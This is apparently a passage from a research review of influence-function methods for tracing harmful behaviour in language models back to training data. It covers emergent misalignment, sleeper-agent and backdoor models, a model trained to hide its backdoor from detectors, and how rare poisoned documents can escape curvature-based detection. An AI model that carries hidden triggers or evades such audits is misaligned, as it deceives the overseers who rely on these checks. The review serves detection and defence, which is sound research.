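Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, each half harmful and half benign. Training on narrow data like these can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The researchers removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained, and had another language model rate how malicious the answers were. Both methods reduced malice, and Concept Influence reduced it more on all four datasets. For insecure code, training on all the data gave a malice score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the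 top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high.

Both methods used EK-FAC, fitted to 5,000 examples with damping of 0.001, so the comparison measures the effect of changing $f$ and doesn't test the curvature approximation. On three of the four datasets, the ranking depended strongly on $f$, with a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 between the two sets of scores. The correlation on the fourth, the medical data, was outside that range.

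Kowal and colleagues also tried a simpler method, the *vector filter*, which takes the dot product of a document's activations with $v$ and uses neither gradients nor curvature. It was 20 times faster and often competitive, but it sometimes failed when the harmful data did not resemble the test questions, as with faulty solutions to maths problems. It gave the best result on a real collection of assistant conversations, 2 to 3 percent of which were toxic. Compared with training on the full collection, training on the 5 percent of conversations it rated safest lowered the malice score from 2.3 to 0.8 and left the instruction-following score unchanged.

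Their experiment on a *sleeper agent*, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, covers the case where an auditor does not know the trigger. They trained a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to give a hostile response whenever a particular tag appeared. They then used sparse crosscoders, which break activations down into interpretable features, to find features that the sleeper training had created. With these features as $v$, Concept Influence found the sleeper examples with an average precision of up to 0.946. The method did not require knowing the trigger or the response, but it did require the model from before the sleeper training and data that included sleeper examples.

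But half of the training examples were sleeper examples, so a random ordering would have scored 0.5. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with ordinary influence functions or other treatments of curvature. It provides evidence for a way of choosing $f$, but almost no evidence about whether EK-FAC preserves the influence of a rare group.

### How the poison rate affects a test of curvature

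A group that makes up 5 or 10 percent of the data does not depend on very flat directions. Suppose that each planted example has a curvature of 1 along a direction that no other data use. With damping of 0.001, the group keeps the following share of its influence:

| Planted examples | Share of the data | Influence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues' sleeper agent | 50% | 99.8% |
| Conditional backdoor | 10% | 99% |
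| Li and colleagues' poisoned instructions | 5% | 98% |
| 250 documents in a million | 0.025% | 20% |
| 250 documents in 160 million | 0.00016% | 0.16% |

The last row corresponds to the corpus of 160 billion tokens. At the poison rates in the first three rows, damping would hardly reduce the group's influence. Saturation makes these tests somewhat more like the rare case, because it lowers the curvature per example. If a model gave each planted response a probability of 0.99, that curvature would be about a hundred times lower, and Li and colleagues' 250 instructions would keep only 33 percent of their influence.

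Small datasets also avoid the sampling problem. Kowal and colleagues could fit EK-FAC to 5,000 examples because half of any such sample was harmful. A sample of 5,000 documents from a corpus with a poison rate of 0.00016 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any planted documents.

### Recognising triggered prompts

Keenan and colleagues tested Bayesian influence functions on backdoored language models, using them to flag suspicious prompts instead of training documents. Their method measures how strongly the loss on a new prompt correlates with the losses on a set of trusted prompts, and flags the prompt if the correlation is weak.

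The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a harmless one. For a simple trigger phrase, the AUC was at least 0.999 on Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B. When the trigger was a fact about the user that the model had to infer from a biography, the AUC was 0.982, compared with 0.454 to 0.761 for four detectors that examine activations. For a model trained to hide the backdoor from such detectors, the AUC was 1.000, while the detectors scored at most 0.910.

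Like the experiment on a digit classifier, these results are evidence that backdoors occupy different directions from normal behaviour. But detecting a backdoor, like detecting the unfamiliar faces in the CelebA test, can succeed without the accurate small eigenvalues that finding the responsible documents depends on. The method could still give an auditor triggered prompts to use as queries when searching for those documents.

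Of these researchers, only Keenan and colleagues varied the poison rate of a backdoor over a wide range, and they used image classifiers. They rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence changes nothing and 1 means it is perfect. The best of the versions of their method that judge each image separately scored 0.93 at a poison rate of 5 percent and 0.63 at 0.1 percent, averaged over several attacks and four datasets. The rating measures how much a defence reduces the attack's success, so it has to be low if the attack rarely worked in the first place. The drop therefore need not mean that rare backdoors are harder to detect.

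### Grammar and facts in pretraining

The cleanest comparison of curvature treatments comes from pretraining and does not involve backdoors. In the test from the introduction, Sindlinger and colleagues counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from a set whose removal made the model fail the query. They ran the test on four grammatical patterns as well as on facts.

All three influence methods used the same compressed gradients, scaled to the same length, and differed only in the curvature matrix. One used no matrix, one used TrackStar's mixture of training and query gradients, and one used K-FAC. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and using no matrix was consistently worst. A better curvature matrix can therefore improve a ranking on its own.

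Results varied more between patterns than between methods. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten contained the pattern. For questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that require a negation, the best result was 51 percent. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best result was 30 percent, while BM25, a standard keyword search, found them perfectly. Each reflexive query compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the pronoun, so the keyword search only had to look for that pronoun.

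Some apparent errors were reasonable. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" is not reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points overall, so models evidently learned many facts from indirect evidence. A backdoor with an artificial trigger would have few such sources, which makes a retrieval test easier to interpret.

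Gradient size also affected this test, but in the opposite direction to Li and colleagues' results. About 22 percent of the top ten sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, which stops large gradients from dominating but gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

### Is parameter space the problem?

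*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, an earlier paper from 2024 by the same four researchers as *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argues more generally that changes in parameters have no clear connection to changes in behaviour. According to Kowal and colleagues, one of its findings is that large influence scores can accompany negligible changes in a model's behaviour. On this view, a better curvature matrix would not help much, and attribution should use activations instead.

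The later results support only part of this diagnosis. TracIn, which uses parameter gradients, found 84 percent of the harmful examples in the conditional backdoor test when used with the answer logit. Deleting the examples it selected removed the backdoor, so the gradients did contain the necessary information. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, by three of the same four researchers, attributes many disagreements between methods to differences in what the methods measure.

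That paper also tested whether activations are inherently better than gradients. In a dataset where 10 percent of the examples had wrong answers, ranking by activation similarity gave an average precision of 0.100. Weighting the similarity by how the loss depends on the model's response to each training example, and by how $f$ depends on its response to the query, raised this to 0.984. Neither weighting was enough alone. RepT also includes a gradient, so its advantage over influence functions may come partly from focusing on the right tokens, not only from using activations.

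### Can a ranking do without curvature?

Reddy and colleagues remove the curvature correction instead of trying to improve its matrices. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, is an existing attribution method without that correction, and it uses gradients only from the last four blocks of the network. They argue that the correction is unnecessary because they use the scores only to rank examples for removal and do not need to know the size of any effect.

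Ranking all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight GPUs. Training without the 20 percent whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses, instead of on the full dataset, lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 47.7 to 37 percent for a Qwen model, from 38 to 30 percent for a Llama model and from 48 to 41 percent for an Olmo model. Filtering by a language model that read the examples had almost no effect.

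They also tested whether gradients could separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code. The queries were harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 percent for a Qwen model.

Reddy and colleagues do not report a version with the curvature correction, so these results do not show whether it helps. Removing a fifth of a dataset also works with a rough ranking, but an auditor who can read only 50 documents out of a million needs the planted ones to rank in the top 0.005 percent.

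Their argument about ranking is wrong in general, because the inverse matrix does not multiply every score by the same number. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* ranked 1,000 training images of clothing for a logistic regression, both by the effect of a single gradient step, which involves no curvature, and by the inverse Hessian. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.043, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Slightly raising an image's weight and re-optimising, which the inverse Hessian approximates, gave nearly the same ranking as deleting the image (0.980).

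In neural networks the benefit is less consistent. The same paper reports a search for wrong labels in a set of small photographs, a fifth of them mislabelled. With the loss as $f$, an inverse-Hessian method had a higher average precision than a gradient dot product on two network architectures, for example 0.535 compared with 0.401 on ResNet-18. On two others, the results were nearly identical.

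For rare data, dropping the matrix has the same effect as making the damping very large. In the earlier example of 250 memorised documents, exact curvature gave a memorised document a score of about 40, and gave 4 to an ordinary document that shared only a common direction with the query. A plain dot product gives the memorised document 0.0001 and the ordinary one 1, so the document the auditor is looking for ranks far below the ordinary one.

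A better choice of $f$ can make up for much of this. If the auditor measures only the decisive token, the query gradient has no component along the common direction, and the ordinary document's score falls to zero. Using the token's logit instead of its loss also keeps the query gradient from shrinking as the model becomes confident, which raises the memorised document's score from 0.0001 to 0.01. This may be why changing $f$ made a large difference in the conditional backdoor test, while TRAK's curvature correction did not.

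However, the auditor has to know which token is decisive, and in practice directions overlap. If an ordinary document has a gradient of length 1 and even 2 percent of it lies along the backdoor's direction, its dot product with the query is 0.02, twice that of a planted document. A million documents could include many like it. Exact curvature would correct for this overlap if the overlap were coincidental and contributed to the score mainly through sharper directions, but not if the ordinary documents really affected the backdoor.

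The best argument for leaving out the curvature matrix is speed, because the time saved can be used to score more of the corpus. An auditor with a triggered prompt and a known bad completion could score every document using gradients from several checkpoints, then retrain without the top-ranked documents. If the behaviour persists, the search may have missed documents whose influence depends on flat directions, and it is then worth taking the extra time to compute a curvature matrix with less damping.
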